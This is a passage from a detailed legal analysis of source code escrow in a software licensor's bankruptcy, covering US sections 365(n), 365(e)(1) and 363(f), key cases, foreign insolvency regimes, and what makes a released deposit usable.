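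The *Lubrizol* judges had read the same provision as giving the licensee only damages. The American Bankruptcy Institute's *Licensee May Continue Using a Trademark after Rejection, Supreme Court Rules* describes the 2019 decision as overruling *Lubrizol* after almost 35 years. Reorg, a bankruptcy news service, notes that the ruling applies to all executory contracts. Raymond's 2007 warning that *Lubrizol* would still govern any licence that failed to meet section 365(n) is therefore out of date.

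Besides trademark licensees, the main beneficiaries of *Mission Product* may be licensees of foreign rights. The statutory definition refers to US patent and copyright law, so Meisler and colleagues thought it unclear whether section 365(n) covered foreign patents and copyrights. One bankruptcy court had applied it to software used in Canada, but without discussing the point. A licensee whose foreign copyright licence falls outside the definition can now rely on *Mission Product* in a US bankruptcy, but a foreign insolvency court might not reach the same result.

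Trademark licensees are better off in one respect than licensees covered by section 365(n). A trademark licensee may be able to deduct its damages from its royalties if ordinary contract law allows it, while a software licensee that elects to retain its rights waives this right of set-off. Justice Sotomayor made this point in a concurring opinion, according to Ballotpedia's *Mission Product Holdings v. Tempnology LLC*.

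Under *Mission Product*, however, the licensee keeps only what it would have kept after an ordinary breach, so a special contract term or a rule of state law could leave it with less. The ruling protects rights that the licensor has already granted, such as permission to run a program. But it does not require the trustee to hand over source code, as paragraph (3) does, or to choose between performance and delivery while the decision on rejection is pending, as paragraph (4) does. A licensee that needs the code still has to bring its licence and escrow agreement within section 365(n).

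## Can a bankruptcy filing itself trigger release?

A licensee cannot safely assume that a bankruptcy filing will trigger release. Many escrow agreements name the licensor's bankruptcy as a release condition, but section 365(e)(1) of the Bankruptcy Code bars enforcement of most contract terms that take effect because a party is insolvent or has filed for bankruptcy (ipso facto clauses). But section 365(n) protects the licensee's right to get source code from an escrow agent. Neither subsection mentions the other, and no court appears to have decided which one prevails when the release condition is the filing itself.

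### What section 365(e)(1) forbids

After a bankruptcy case begins, nobody may terminate or modify the debtor's executory contract, or any right or obligation under it, solely because of a term that depends on:

- the debtor's insolvency or financial condition at any time before the case closes;
- the start of the bankruptcy case; or
- a trustee taking charge, or a custodian having done so before the case began.

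The rule gives a company a chance to reorganise. If every customer and supplier could end their contracts on the day of the filing, there might be no business left to save. The rule also covers insolvency, so replacing "files a petition" with "becomes insolvent" does not avoid it.

A licensee might answer that a release does not terminate or modify anything, because the licence continues, the licensee keeps paying, and the agent only does what it promised at signing. The trustee would reply that the licensor had a right to keep its code in escrow until the filing ended that right. I think the trustee has the better argument, because the parties also agree to termination clauses at signing, and the statute still makes those unenforceable.

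The word "solely" lets the licensee seek release on grounds other than the bankruptcy filing. Suppose the payroll licensor files for Chapter 11 on 1 June 2027, having already left a critical fault unrepaired beyond the cure period. The hospital can base its release request on the fault instead of the filing.

### Text against purpose

The trustee can also point to the wording of section 365(n), which protects the licensee's rights "as provided in" its contracts. If section 365(e)(1) has made the release condition unenforceable, the contracts provide no right to the code for the trustee to interfere with. Congress could have written an exception for escrow in 1988 but did not, and *Lubrizol* shows that a court may apply the statute as written.

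The licensee can reply that section 365(n) is newer and more specific, and expressly covers getting the code "from another entity". Congress wanted to restore confidence in licensing. The Senate report, in a passage Raymond quotes, asked courts to be "sensitive to the reasonable practices" of the parties, and lawyers were already listing bankruptcy as a release condition in their escrow forms.

But the report's escrow example concerns a licensor that becomes unable or unwilling to supply its product. A company in Chapter 11 may still be able and willing to do so. The argument from purpose is therefore strong once the trustee has rejected the licence and stopped support, but much weaker on the day of the filing.

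In 2007, Raymond thought that a logical reading of congressional intent favoured release. He was less sure that courts would adopt that reading, since they might follow the text and leave Congress to correct the result, as it did after *Lubrizol*. He found no decision on the point, and a general web search turned up none since, though a legal database might contain one.

The closest later ruling comes from a case that began in 2016. The company AGS asked Judge Barnes, a bankruptcy judge in Illinois, to compel Bluberi Gaming Technologies to perform under section 365(n)(4). He refused because AGS had not shown that it had a contractual right to the performance it wanted. The ruling is consistent with the trustee's view that the section protects only rights the contract gives, but it does not settle the conflict.

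Practising lawyers have taken both sides, and at least one seems to have changed his mind. In 1986 Philip Warden and a co-author, whom Raymond quotes, advised that "in no event" should a bankruptcy filing trigger delivery of source code. After Congress added section 365(n), *Bankruptcy Issues in Copyright* (Westermeier, Warden and Damonte 2010) said that terms requiring delivery on the licensor's bankruptcy are enforceable. *Strategies Relating to the U.S. Bankruptcy Laws and Information Technology* (Westermeier 2010) says the same. Neither work cites a court decision for this, so a licensee should treat it as an argument that experienced lawyers would make but a court might reject.

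### How the automatic stay can block a request

Even if a release condition is valid, the licensee may not be able to collect the deposit directly from the escrow agent. The stay forbids any act to obtain possession of the estate's property or to exercise control over it. Conley and Bryan (1985), in *Software Escrow in Bankruptcy*, warn that this covers self-help as well as lawsuits. If the deposit belongs to the estate, a licensee that tries to collect it from the agent risks contempt of court.

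*Computer Communications v. Codex* (1987) shows that terminating a contract because the other party filed for bankruptcy can be an expensive mistake. According to Contreras, Codex had agreed to buy computer equipment from Computer Communications (CCI), which filed for Chapter 11 two days after the parties signed. Codex terminated the contract under a clause that made bankruptcy a default. When CCI objected, Codex also relied on a clause that allowed termination on notice and partial payment.

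The district court held that section 365(e)(1) barred the termination. The Ninth Circuit upheld the judgment because Codex had violated the stay. The contract was property of the estate, so Codex needed the bankruptcy court's permission to end it, even with a valid reason. Westermeier and colleagues put the damages at $4.75 million, and Raymond notes that they included punitive damages because the violation was wilful.

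A licensee therefore cannot avoid the stay just by replacing a bankruptcy clause with one based on poor support. The case is not an exact parallel, though, because CCI lost a customer when Codex terminated, whereas a licensee that asks for the deposit keeps its licence and goes on paying. The ruling also came a year before Congress enacted section 365(n).

The licensee is in a much stronger position if it already has the code. In *United States v. Inslaw* (1991), which Contreras reprints in part, the software company Inslaw had supplied the Department of Justice with a case-tracking program. It had delivered tapes of the source and object code and installed an enhanced version in 22 prosecutors' offices. The Department claimed it could use the enhancements without paying more. After Inslaw filed for Chapter 11 in February 1985, the Department kept using the program and installed it in 23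 more offices.

The bankruptcy court found that the Department had wilfully violated the stay by exercising control over Inslaw's trade secrets. The D.C. Circuit reversed. The Department already held its copies under a claim of right, and the stay exists to prevent creditors from dismantling the estate in a rush to get paid. Under the bankruptcy court's reasoning, anyone who acted on their own view of a dispute with a bankrupt company would risk a penalty if that view proved wrong. Inslaw could still sue for breach of contract or misuse of its trade secrets.

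The outcome can therefore depend on whether the customer receives the code before the filing. In the earlier payroll example, the hospital could request the deposit on 24 March 2027 and, if nobody objected, would receive it in late April. If the licensor files on 1 June, the hospital already has the code, and *Inslaw* supports its continued use. If the licensor files on 12 April, the agent still has the code.

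The hospital could then cite *In re Beck*, which Conley and Bryan describe. The court there allowed a licence to end after the filing because the other party had already given notice and only time had to pass. The hospital's case is weaker because on 12 April the licensor could still send a contrary instruction and the agent had not yet handed anything over.

The licensee can also argue that section 365(n) bars the trustee from interfering with the licensee's rights. It would be odd if the stay blocked a release that the trustee could not block. But the section does not expressly lift the stay. Westermeier and colleagues think it is unclear whether the licensee needs the court's permission, and they advise asking for it.

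The court can lift the stay if, for example, the licensee's interest lacks adequate protection. According to Conley and Bryan, the court can act without hearing the other side if delay would cause irreparable harm, and the stay ends if the court holds no hearing within 30 days of the request. Applying to the court costs much less than Codex paid.

### Does the deposit belong to the estate?

If the deposit fell outside the estate, the ban on taking the estate's property would not apply to it. The best authority for that argument is *In re Newcomb* (1984). *The Bankruptcy Code, the Copyright Act, and Transactions in Computer Software* (Hemnes and Montgomery, 1987) applies the case to source code.

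The US government had won a money judgment against Newcomb. He appealed and placed enough money in escrow with a bank to pay the judgment. If he lost the appeal, the government would get the money, and if he won, he would get it back. He lost, but filed for bankruptcy before the bank had paid. His trustee claimed the money for his creditors.

The Eighth Circuit ruled for the government. Under Missouri law, Newcomb had transferred an equitable interest in the money when he set up the escrow, so a court would protect the government's claim even though he still had legal title. He had kept only a chance of getting the money back, and he lost that chance when he lost the appeal. The court also held that the escrow was not an executory contract, because only the bank had anything left to do.

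A software licensee could argue that the licensor likewise parted with a copy of its code when it sent the deposit to the agent. Hemnes and Montgomery think *Newcomb* strongly supports escrow in bankruptcy, at least when the arrangement is simple. Source code escrow is seldom simple because the licensor has to keep sending new versions, which makes a court more likely to find the agreement executory. Hemnes and Montgomery expect that the trustee could then refuse to send updates but could not recover versions already deposited.

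Even if the disk in the vault belongs to the agent, the copyright and trade secrets in the code still pass to the estate.

Another difficulty is that the condition in *Newcomb* occurred before the filing. If the filing is the release condition, the licensee's claim is still contingent until the moment the estate is created. Conley and Bryan contrast *Newcomb* with *Heckler Land Development*, in which a builder had put money in escrow to guarantee its work for a town and filed for bankruptcy before finishing. The court rejected the town's claim to the money. Conley and Bryan suggest it did so because the claim's validity and amount were still uncertain.

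Section 541(c)(1) may also defeat a bankruptcy clause, because it brings the debtor's property into the estate despite any contract term that would take the property away on insolvency or bankruptcy. Conley and Bryan conclude that a clause transferring the licensor's code on either event would probably be void. So a licensee that used *Newcomb* to argue that its escrow was not executory, and therefore outside section 365(e)(1), could still lose under section 541(c)(1).

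Hemnes and Montgomery warn that if a deposit was made in the 90 days before the bankruptcy filing, a trustee may be able to recover it as a preference, meaning a transfer that unfairly favours one creditor over the others. Newcomb had set up the escrow earlier than that, but the newest version of the code, which the licensee most wants, is the most likely to fall within the 90 days.

Conley and Bryan recommend that the licensor assign the physical copy to the agent or the licensee to keep the deposit out of the estate. They also recommend that the agent destroy an unused deposit instead of returning it. SourceFile's form requires the agent to return the deposit, which a trustee could cite as proof that the licensor never gave it up. Licensors have a reason to resist assigning the copy, because transferring title to it can weaken their trade secret protection.

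### Release conditions compared

The table assumes that both contracts fall under section 365(n) and that, after a rejection, the licensee chooses to keep its licence. Even where release is possible, the licensee would be wise to ask the court about the stay first.

| Release condition | Trustee undecided | Trustee has rejected the licence | Trustee has assumed the licence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bankruptcy filing | **Doubtful.** Section 365(e)(1) conflicts with 365(n)(4); Raymond found no decision | **Uncertain, but more promising.** The Senate report favours release; Westermeier and colleagues call such terms enforceable but cite no case | **Weak.** Section 365(e)(1) applies, and Raymond expects courts to side with a licensor that is performing |
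| Failure to perform | **Fairly secure** if the licensee can prove the failure. Section 365(n)(4) and the Senate report | **Secure.** Section 365(n)(3); rejection is itself a breach under 365(g) | **Weak for old failures,** which the trustee must cure under 365(b). **Better for new ones,** under the contract's own terms |
| Rejection of the licence | **Not available yet** | **Secure.** Section 365(n)(3); Raymond notes that rejection is not on the 365(e)(1) list | **Not available,** because the trustee has kept the licence |

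"Secure" here describes the wording of the statute, because the table is based on very few decisions. Whichever condition the parties choose, the licensee also needs a present grant to avoid the problem in *Storm Technology*.

### Relying on performance or rejection

The usual advice is to make failed support, rejection of the licence, or both a trigger for release. A licensee should normally include both. A Chapter 11 trustee may take months to decide whether to reject a licence, and a clause limited to rejection would leave the hospital waiting even if support had stopped on the first day. A clause limited to failed support may require evidence about faults and deadlines, even when a court order could prove rejection.

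Conley and Bryan also suggest stating in the agreement why adequate maintenance matters to the licensee. Stating the reason makes it harder for a trustee to argue that the support condition is really a financial condition.

Under these clauses, the code stays in escrow if the bankrupt licensor keeps performing, because neither condition has occurred. In principle the licensee has little to complain about, since its software is still supported. But the hospital may reasonably doubt that a company in Chapter 11 can keep its best engineers for another year, and by the time support fails there may be nobody left who can explain the code.

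A release condition that applies when key engineering staff are no longer available would protect the licensee sooner, and it is not on the section 365(e)(1) list. Raymond thinks that, unless a court read the ban on ipso facto clauses broadly enough to cover this condition, the licensor would have to accept it or reject the escrow agreement, and rejection would lead to release anyway. Like Baldia's layoff condition, it would need a numerical threshold to be workable.

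Raymond warns that a licensee that gets the code before the trustee has decided may lose access to it if the trustee later assumes the licence. The hospital could spend the summer training programmers on the payroll code and have to give the code up in the autumn, though it would have its support back.

### Why lawyers still write bankruptcy clauses

Even so, many licences let one party terminate if the other becomes insolvent or files for bankruptcy, according to a Thomson Reuters article published during the COVID-19 pandemic. Westermeier and colleagues include such a clause in their specimen licence, although they say it is unenforceable against a bankrupt party.

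Contreras collects several explanations from bankruptcy experts. Some lawyers may be copying forms from before the current law took effect in 1979. Others want a clause that might work in a foreign insolvency, or that would become useful if Congress changed the law.

Section 365(e)(1) does not affect a licensee that receives the code before any bankruptcy case begins, but once a case has begun, its ban also covers clauses based on insolvency. Another explanation, that the ban covers only formal bankruptcy cases and so may not apply to a clause based on other signs of insolvency, is therefore only partly right.

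Including the clause also makes practical sense because it takes almost no effort and the trustee may not object. A Chapter 7 trustee who sees little value in the code may consent to its release, but one who hopes to sell the code will probably resist, since a buyer may pay less if licensees already have copies.

A bankruptcy clause therefore does little harm alongside other release conditions, but it is dangerous as the only one, as Raymond found it was in many existing agreements. If a court refused to enforce it, the licensee would have no release condition left, even if the licensor had stopped all support.

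## Can a sale of the software or a foreign insolvency defeat release?

Either a sale of the software or a foreign insolvency can defeat release. A release condition based on failed support avoids the ban on ipso facto clauses, but the trustee may still be able to sell the software to a buyer who takes it without the old licences. The licensee has the best chance of preventing this before the court approves the sale. If the licensor has its main business abroad, that country's insolvency law usually governs what happens to its contracts, and it may contain nothing as detailed as section 365(n).

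### Release conditions tied to assignment

A trustee who sells a software business often wants to transfer its customer contracts too. Section 365(f) of the Bankruptcy Code allows this even if a contract forbids assignment, as long as the trustee first assumes the contract and gives adequate assurance that the buyer will perform it. Under section 365(f)(3), nobody may then use a term triggered by the assignment to terminate or modify the contract, or a right or obligation under it. Raymond warns that a trustee could use this rule against an escrow agreement that releases the source code when the licensor assigns the licence.

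The licensee could reply, as with a bankruptcy clause, that a release does not change the contract. But its case is weaker here because the trustee must already have dealt with the old defaults to assume the contract, and a buyer is ready to provide support.

A software customer usually can't veto the buyer either. Section 365(c) blocks an assignment if other law lets the other party refuse a substitute, but Raymond thinks that other law mainly protects patent and copyright owners. He cites a review by Primoff and Weinberger, who found that the section did not stop a bankrupt licensor from assigning a non-exclusive licence, and who found no case law on exclusive ones.

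The licensee can still contest whether there is adequate assurance that the buyer will perform the contract. The hospital in the payroll example could ask how many payroll engineers the buyer will employ, whether they have compiled the program, and who will supply next year's tax tables. It should ask before the court approves the assignment, because section 365(k) frees the estate from liability for breaches after the assignment, leaving the hospital with a claim against the buyer alone.

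Some escrow agreements release the code unless a new owner joins the escrow agreement within a set period, such as 30 days. In bankruptcy, the value of such a clause depends on how the buyer acquires the software. If the trustee assigns the licence and the escrow agreement together, the buyer has already taken on the licensor's duties, so the clause adds little. If the trustee sells the code without the contracts, section 365(f)(3) does not apply because nothing has been assigned, but the buyer will rely on section 363(f) instead.

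### Selling the software without the licence

Section 363(f) lets a trustee sell property "free and clear of any interest" that someone else has in it, as long as at least one of five conditions is met. Buyers like such sales because they know what they are getting, and they may pay more.

| Condition | Does it fit a software licensee? |
|---|---|
| Other law permits a sale free of the interest | Usually not. Under section 205(e) of the Copyright Act, a signed, written non-exclusive licence survives a later sale of the copyright |
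| The holder of the interest consents | Yes, if the licensee agrees, and some courts treat silence as agreement |
| The interest is a lien, and the price exceeds all liens on the property | No, because a licence is not a lien |
| There is a genuine dispute about the interest | Perhaps, for example if the licensor had already tried to terminate for non-payment |
| A court could make the holder accept money instead | Arguable, and more likely if the contract lets the licensor buy out the licence |

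Mondaq's *Reconciling Section 365(h) of the Bankruptcy Code with Sections 363(f) and 544(a)* interprets the last two conditions narrowly for leases and predicts that section 363(f) will rarely apply to a well-documented lease. The same should be largely true of a well-documented software licence, so consent is the condition to worry about most.

In the leading case, Qualitech ran a steel mill in Indiana and leased land there to Precision for ten years at $1 a year. Precision built a warehouse on the land and stocked it with supplies for the mill. Qualitech filed for Chapter 11 in March 1999, and in August the bankruptcy court approved a sale of nearly all its assets to its senior lenders for $180 million, free of other interests. Precision had notice of the hearing but did not object. Talks about keeping the lease failed, and in December the new owner changed the locks.

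Precision relied on section 365(h), which lets a tenant stay if a bankrupt landlord rejects its lease. The Seventh Circuit ruled against it in *Precision Industries, Inc. v. Qualitech Steel SBQ, LLC* (Rovner, 2003), holding that a lease is an "interest" that a sale can extinguish. Section 365(h) deals with rejection and does not mention sales, and a tenant who fears a sale can ask for adequate protection under section 363(e). Neither side disputed that the sale met one of the five conditions, so the court assumed that it did. *Qualitech* therefore does not decide the issue for a licensee who disputes that point.

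The lawyer Benjamin Halasz, whom Raymond cites, soon warned that the same reasoning might apply to software, because Congress had modelled section 365(n) on section 365(h). A trustee could sell the payroll program without rejecting the hospital's licence, then argue that the protections triggered by rejection did not apply.

Software licensees have two arguments that Precision lacked. First, once they have made a written request, section 365(n)(4) bars interference with their rights even before rejection, and a sale that wiped out those rights would surely breach it. Second, Raymond points out that the owner of a program can sell it while existing customers go on using their copies, whereas two parties cannot easily share a piece of land.

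Other courts have been reluctant to follow *Qualitech* even for land. Christensen (2024) says the decision departed from a decade of bankruptcy court rulings that had protected tenants, and defends a "middle-ground view" that relies on adequate protection and the conditions in section 363(f). In 2022 the Fifth Circuit, in *In re Royal Street Bistro, L.L.C.*, declined to halt the sale of a Bourbon Street property but cautioned courts against "blithely accepting" *Qualitech*'s reasoning. The tenants there lost because a lender's mortgage ranked ahead of their leases, so the lender could have extinguished the leases even without a bankruptcy.

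The most helpful decision for licensees is *In re Crumbs Bake Shop, Inc* (Kaplan, 2014). Crumbs, a cupcake chain, had licensed its trademark and trade secrets to six companies before it filed for Chapter 11 in July 2014. On 27 August the court approved a sale of its assets free of other interests, and the next day Crumbs asked to reject the licences. The buyer wanted the judge to confirm that the licensees' rights had ended, but he refused. He pointed out that a buyer can investigate the licences beforehand and offer less, and that the extra money from a sale free of the licences would mostly go to lenders.

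According to Jones Day's *Court Rules That Trademark Licensees Are Protected by Section 365(n)* (2015), Kaplan held that a sale under section 363(f) cannot extinguish a licensee's rights under section 365(n) unless the licensee consents. Weil's *Crumbs Bake Shop Finds Layers of Rights Under a Rejected Trademark License* finds the basis for this part of the ruling less than clear. Kaplan is a single bankruptcy judge, and no federal appeals court appears to have decided the question for intellectual property. *Qualitech* still binds the lower courts in Illinois, Indiana and Wisconsin, and the Ninth Circuit essentially adopted its reading for leases in 2017. Štorha lists the trustee's power to sell the software regardless of the licensee's rights among the obstacles to escrow, which is a sensible warning, though the law is less settled than she suggests.

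### Objecting in time

A licensee that ignores a sale notice may lose rights it could have kept. In *FutureSource v Reuters*, a 2002 case about a licence to market data, the Seventh Circuit treated a failure to object after notice as consent. That consent would satisfy section 363(f) even if the trustee could not meet any of the other four conditions.

A licensee has little time to object to a sale. Under the federal bankruptcy rules, creditors normally get at least 21 days' notice of a sale outside the ordinary course of business and must object at least 7 days before the sale date, though the court can change both periods. If the payroll licensor gives notice on 2 August 2027 of a sale on 23 August, the hospital has until 16 August. The notice may describe the property only as "substantially all assets", so somebody at the hospital has to recognise the licensor's name and call a lawyer.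 In *Crumbs*, 44 days passed between the request for a sale and the order approving it.

The hospital's objection should do several things at once:

- state that the hospital does not consent, and that the sale meets none of the other four conditions;
- ask for adequate protection under section 363(e), ideally an order that the buyer takes the software subject to the licence and the escrow agreement;
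- point to the hospital's written request under section 365(n)(4), which it should already have sent.

Section 363(e) protects the licensee only "on request". If the licensee asks, the court must prohibit the sale or attach the conditions needed to protect the licensee's interest. But the court might decide that money is enough, which would not help a hospital that needs a working payroll program. The hospital should therefore bring evidence of how long a replacement would take to install, as well as what it would cost.

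A licensee's interest may also have no value to protect. In *Royal Street Bistro*, the court saw no duty to provide adequate protection because the mortgage had priority over the leases and left them worthless. Most software customers are in a better position, since Article 9 of the Uniform Commercial Code lets an ordinary non-exclusive licensee keep its rights despite a lender's security interest in the software.

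Even a doubtful objection can be worth making, because a buyer in a hurry may accept one paying customer's licence rather than delay the closing. After the closing the licensee has much less leverage, because section 363(m) generally protects a good-faith buyer from a successful appeal unless the objector obtained a stay of the sale.

### Qimonda and the German administrator

Qimonda, a German maker of memory chips, entered insolvency in Munich in January 2009. Its main assets were about 10,000 patents, some 4,000 of them American. Samsung, IBM, Intel and other companies held cross-licences, in which each side lets the other use its patents. These are common in the industry because a new chip may involve too many patents to design around.

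The administrator, Michael Jaffé, wrote to tell the licensees that their licences were no longer enforceable. He relied on section 103 of the German Insolvency Code, which lets an administrator choose whether to perform an unfinished contract and has no exception like section 365(n). He planned to license the patents again for cash.

To control the American patents, Jaffé went to a US court under Chapter 15 of the Bankruptcy Code, which governs cooperation with foreign insolvencies and is based on a United Nations model law. The court's order made section 365 apply. When licensees invoked section 365(n), Jaffé asked the court to exclude it, and in November 2009 the bankruptcy judge agreed. The judge wrote, in a passage quoted by the law firm Cooley, that American proceedings should "supplement, but not supplant" the German one. He feared that applying each country's law would break up the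 portfolio and reduce its value.

The licensees appealed, and a district court sent the case back because it was not satisfied that the judge had weighed their interests properly. Section 1522 allows this kind of help to a foreign administrator only if creditors and other interested parties are sufficiently protected.

At a four-day hearing, Jaffé offered new licences on reasonable terms. His expert put the royalties at about $47 million a year, a small fraction of what the licensees spent on research. The licensees replied that they had built factories in reliance on the old licences. A new plant could cost more than $5 billion, and a company that has built one can no longer avoid a patent by choosing a different design. The bankruptcy court accepted that this risk was real and applied section 365(n) to the American patents.

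Writing for the Fourth Circuit in *Dr. Michael Jaffe v. Samsung Electronics Company*, Niemeyer (2013) upheld the bankruptcy court's decision. The US government had sided with Jaffé, arguing that section 365(n) could not constrain German insolvency law in Germany. Niemeyer answered that the bankruptcy court had only attached a condition to the powers Jaffé wanted over assets in the United States. The Supreme Court declined to review the case (ArentFox Schiff, *US Supreme Court Declines to Review Fourth Circuit Decision*).

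The ruling helps software licensees of foreign companies but guarantees them little. It covered only the American patents. WilmerHale's *In re Qimonda AG* stresses that the balancing depends on the facts, and a single hospital has no investment comparable to billions of dollars in chip factories. National Law Review's *Another US Court of Appeals Decision Protects US Creditors* notes that the Fourth Circuit also left open whether cancelling the licences would violate US public policy. A 2013 House bill would have made section 365(n) apply automatically in Chapter 15 cases, but it never became law. And if a foreign administrator never asks a US court for help, the court has no order to attach a condition to.

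A foreign licensor that does ask for part of American bankruptcy law may have more of it applied than it requested. The Canadian gaming company Bluberi first sought only the ban on ipso facto clauses. Barnes (2016), in *In re Bluberi Gaming Technologies Inc*, questioned whether a foreign company should be able to choose single provisions, and his final recognition order applied all of section 365.

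This did not help AGS, the licensee, because two of its contracts conflicted. The main contract allowed access to the source code only for repairs that Bluberi had failed to make, but a separate agreement with the agent let AGS retrieve the code on one business day's notice. Barnes held that the stricter main contract prevailed. In *FilmFlex*, the licensee obtained its code because the main contract had the more generous terms.

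### Release on insolvency in four other countries

In England, a release on the licensor's insolvency will probably hold. The anti-deprivation rule invalidates a contract term that removes an asset from a company because it has become insolvent. But in *Belmont Park v BNY* (2011), the UK Supreme Court declined to apply the rule to a commercially sensible arrangement made in good faith and not to evade insolvency law. Escrow has an obvious commercial purpose, and after a release the licensor keeps its copyright and its own copy of the code.

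Section 233B of the Insolvency Act 1986, added by the Corporate Insolvency and Governance Act 2020, stops suppliers from ending a contract because their customer has entered an insolvency procedure. Here the insolvent licensor is the supplier, so the section does not affect the hospital's rights under its licence. But the escrow agent supplies a service to the licensor, and the section also disables terms under which "any other thing would take place" because of the insolvency. An administrator could argue that this includes a release. That argument stretches a rule meant to keep struggling companies supplied, and a licensee can avoid it with a release condition based on failed support.

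England has no equivalent of section 365(n), and a liquidator can disclaim an unprofitable contract. If the licensor is in administration and disputes the release, the licensee needs the administrator's consent or the court's permission to sue.

In Germany, a release condition based only on insolvency is risky. Section 119 of the Insolvency Code voids advance agreements that restrict the administrator's choice under section 103. In 2022 the Federal Court of Justice accepted that some insolvency-based termination clauses can be valid if the parties had an objective justification for them at signing. A licensee could argue that escrow meets this test, but the 2022 case did not involve software.

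A 2005 judgment of the same court offers a safer model. A software contract transferred the source code and the rights in it to the licensee on condition that a party terminated for good cause. The condition was met only after the insolvency proceedings had opened, but the court upheld the transfer. The licensor had disposed of the rights before its insolvency, subject to the condition, and the condition did not depend on insolvency. Under both German and American law, drafters are thus safer with a present grant and a release condition based on performance.

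Jaffé may also have read section 103 too broadly. The American courts only assumed that he was right about German law, and in 2015 the Federal Court of Justice held that a licence normally falls outside the section once the licensor has granted it and the licensee has paid in full. The licence of a hospital that pays each year for software and support would probably still fall under it. Štorha notes that German law has no special rule for software licences when the licensor becomes insolvent.

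In Canada, a licensee's right to use the software is better protected than its right to have the source code released. Large companies reorganise under the Companies' Creditors Arrangement Act, which can also be used to sell the business, according to Blakes' *Overview of the Companies' Creditors Arrangement Act* (2025). Under section 32(6), a licensee that keeps performing its obligations can keep using the intellectual property after the licensor disclaims the contract. Since November 2019, section 36(8) has given it the same protection when the licensor sells the property. These provisions settle for Canada the question that *Qualitech* raised for American licensees.

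These provisions protect a right "to use" intellectual property and do not mention source code or escrow. Section 34 bars anyone from terminating or amending an agreement only because the company is insolvent or has begun proceedings, so a Canadian licensor can make much the same argument against release as an American one. The Canadian anti-deprivation rule is also stricter than the English one. In *Chandos Construction v Deloitte* (2020), the Supreme Court of Canada judged a clause by its effect on the estate and struck it down despite the parties' good intentions. Release on insolvency alone is therefore doubtful, but courts are much more likely to enforce release for failed support.

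In **Australia**, release is likely to hold. For contracts made since July 2018, the Corporations Act stays rights that arise merely because a company has entered administration, but the regulations exempt contracts for keeping software code or passwords in escrow. The exemption may not cover the software licence itself, so if the licence grants permission to modify the code only when administration begins, that permission could be stayed. A licence that grants the permission from the start avoids this problem.

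An Australian liquidator can still disclaim contracts. In *Willmott Growers* (2013), the High Court allowed a liquidator to disclaim leases and so end the tenants' interests in the land. A licensee with a valid release condition should claim the deposit before a liquidator considers whether to disclaim the licence.

### What a choice-of-law clause can secure

A choice-of-law clause can settle how a court reads the contract, including what counts as a material breach and what the licensee may do with the code after release. In *Bluberi*, Barnes used New York law to decide whether the agreement with the agent had changed the main contract.

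The parties cannot choose the licensor's insolvency law in the same way. In the European Union, Regulation 2015/848 generally applies the law of the country where the proceedings open, including to their effect on current contracts. Main proceedings open in the country where the company has its centre of main interests, which it can move after signing. A German licensor and a Texas hospital may choose New York law and write that section 365(n) applies, but an administrator in Munich would still apply section 103. Cooley recommends mentioning section 365(n) in a licence because it may help persuade an American trustee or judge, but accepts that the mention does not bind the court.

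The clause offers more protection if the dispute reaches a court in the country whose law the parties chose. In *Fibria v Pan Ocean* (2014), the administrator of an insolvent Korean shipping company asked the English High Court to stop a customer from using the insolvency as grounds to terminate an English-law contract. Korean law would have barred the termination. The judge refused, holding that the British version of the UN model law did not allow him to apply Korean insolvency law to the contract.

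The location of the escrow agent and the deposit may matter as much as the choice of law. If the agent operates only in London and keeps the code there, a foreign administrator who wants to stop the release will probably need help from an English court. If the agent has its office and servers in the licensor's own country, a local judge can order the agent to keep the deposit, even if English law governs the contract.

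## What makes a released deposit usable?

A released deposit is usable if the licensee can use it to build a working copy of the software without the licensor's help, has permission to change the code, and can find programmers to do the work. Deposits often fail the first condition. FilmFlex complained that its file was useless while its licensor was still in business and could have sent a better one, but a licensee whose licensor has closed can't ask for a replacement.

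Escrow sometimes works as intended. ASIS International's *With It You Get Escrow* (2005) describes Trans World, a company whose software developer went out of business. Trans World had already paid for a thorough test of the deposit, so it had what it needed to re-create the software. Escrow and testing together typically come to just under 5% of the cost of the code.

### What belongs in the deposit

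Source code alone is seldom enough to make a deposit usable. In *A Framework for Automated Verification in Software Escrow*, Weigl, Binder and colleagues also list licences for components, documentation, test cases, design models, compilers, configuration files, and any databases the program uses. One missing item can keep the software from running. If the payroll program needs a settings file that existed only on an engineer's laptop, the hospital may have every line of code and still be unable to run it.

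According to The Computer & Internet Lawyer, the deposit can leave out tools the licensee could buy elsewhere, as long as it lists them with version numbers. But tools go off the market, so a licensee that expects to use the software for ten years should ask for copies where the tools' licences allow it. If the licensor insists on encrypting the deposit, the agent should check that the licensee's keys work.

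Sometimes the licensor has never written proper build instructions, so the contract should say whether the licensor must write them and who pays. The parties should settle this early, because a bankrupt licensor's trustee does not have to write them.

### Keeping the deposit current

Meeker, reprinted in Contreras, says that licensors often fail to update deposits properly. Suppose the hospital runs version 6.3 of the payroll program, but the agent holds version 6.0 from two years earlier. The hospital's programmers could repair the fault in 6.0, but the repaired version would lack two years of tax changes and might not read the current database. They would have to redo much of the licensor's work before they could run payroll.

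Pillion, in *Contract Corner*, suggests requiring updates either at fixed intervals or within a set time after each new release. The second option suits licensees better because it ties the deposit to the software they run. The agent should also notify the licensee of every deposit, so that a hospital that installs version 6.3 and hears nothing knows to complain. But a notice shows only that something arrived, and the licensor may have sent the wrong files.

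### Code the licensor cannot pass on

Meeker uses two invented companies to illustrate a "flow-down problem." DevCo licenses software to DistyCo, which builds it into a product for its own customers. The customers want an escrow in case DistyCo fails. But DistyCo probably has no right to license DevCo's source code to them, and DevCo would not want another company's failure to expose its secrets.

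Her solution applies if DistyCo materially breaches its support duties to a customer. DevCo must then either take over the support and give the customer its own escrow, or tell the agent to release DevCo's code to the customer with a licence to use it. Because DevCo chooses, it can keep its code secret by providing the support itself.

The hospital could face the same problem if its payroll program contains another company's tax calculator. The Computer & Internet Lawyer points out that the other company may still be in business and able to support its part, so the licence should let the hospital show that company the payroll code. Meeker thinks open-source components, by contrast, are ideal for escrow, because the licensor can deposit the exact versions it used without worrying about whether it has the right to include them.

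### What verification detects

Iron Mountain's *Escrow verification services FAQ* describes a standard visual inspection and four levels of further testing. The last column of this table is inferred from what each test leaves out.

| Test | What the agent does | What it can reveal | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visual inspection | Compares the items received with the licensor's list | A missing or mislabelled disk | Whether the disk holds the right code |
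| Level 1: inventory and analysis | Examines the files and looks for build instructions | Missing instructions or tools | Mistakes in the instructions |
| Level 2: compile test | Recreates the development environment and compiles the code | Missing libraries | Code for the wrong version |
| Level 3: binary comparison | Compares the compiled files with those the licensee runs | An outdated or altered version | Problems installing and running the program |
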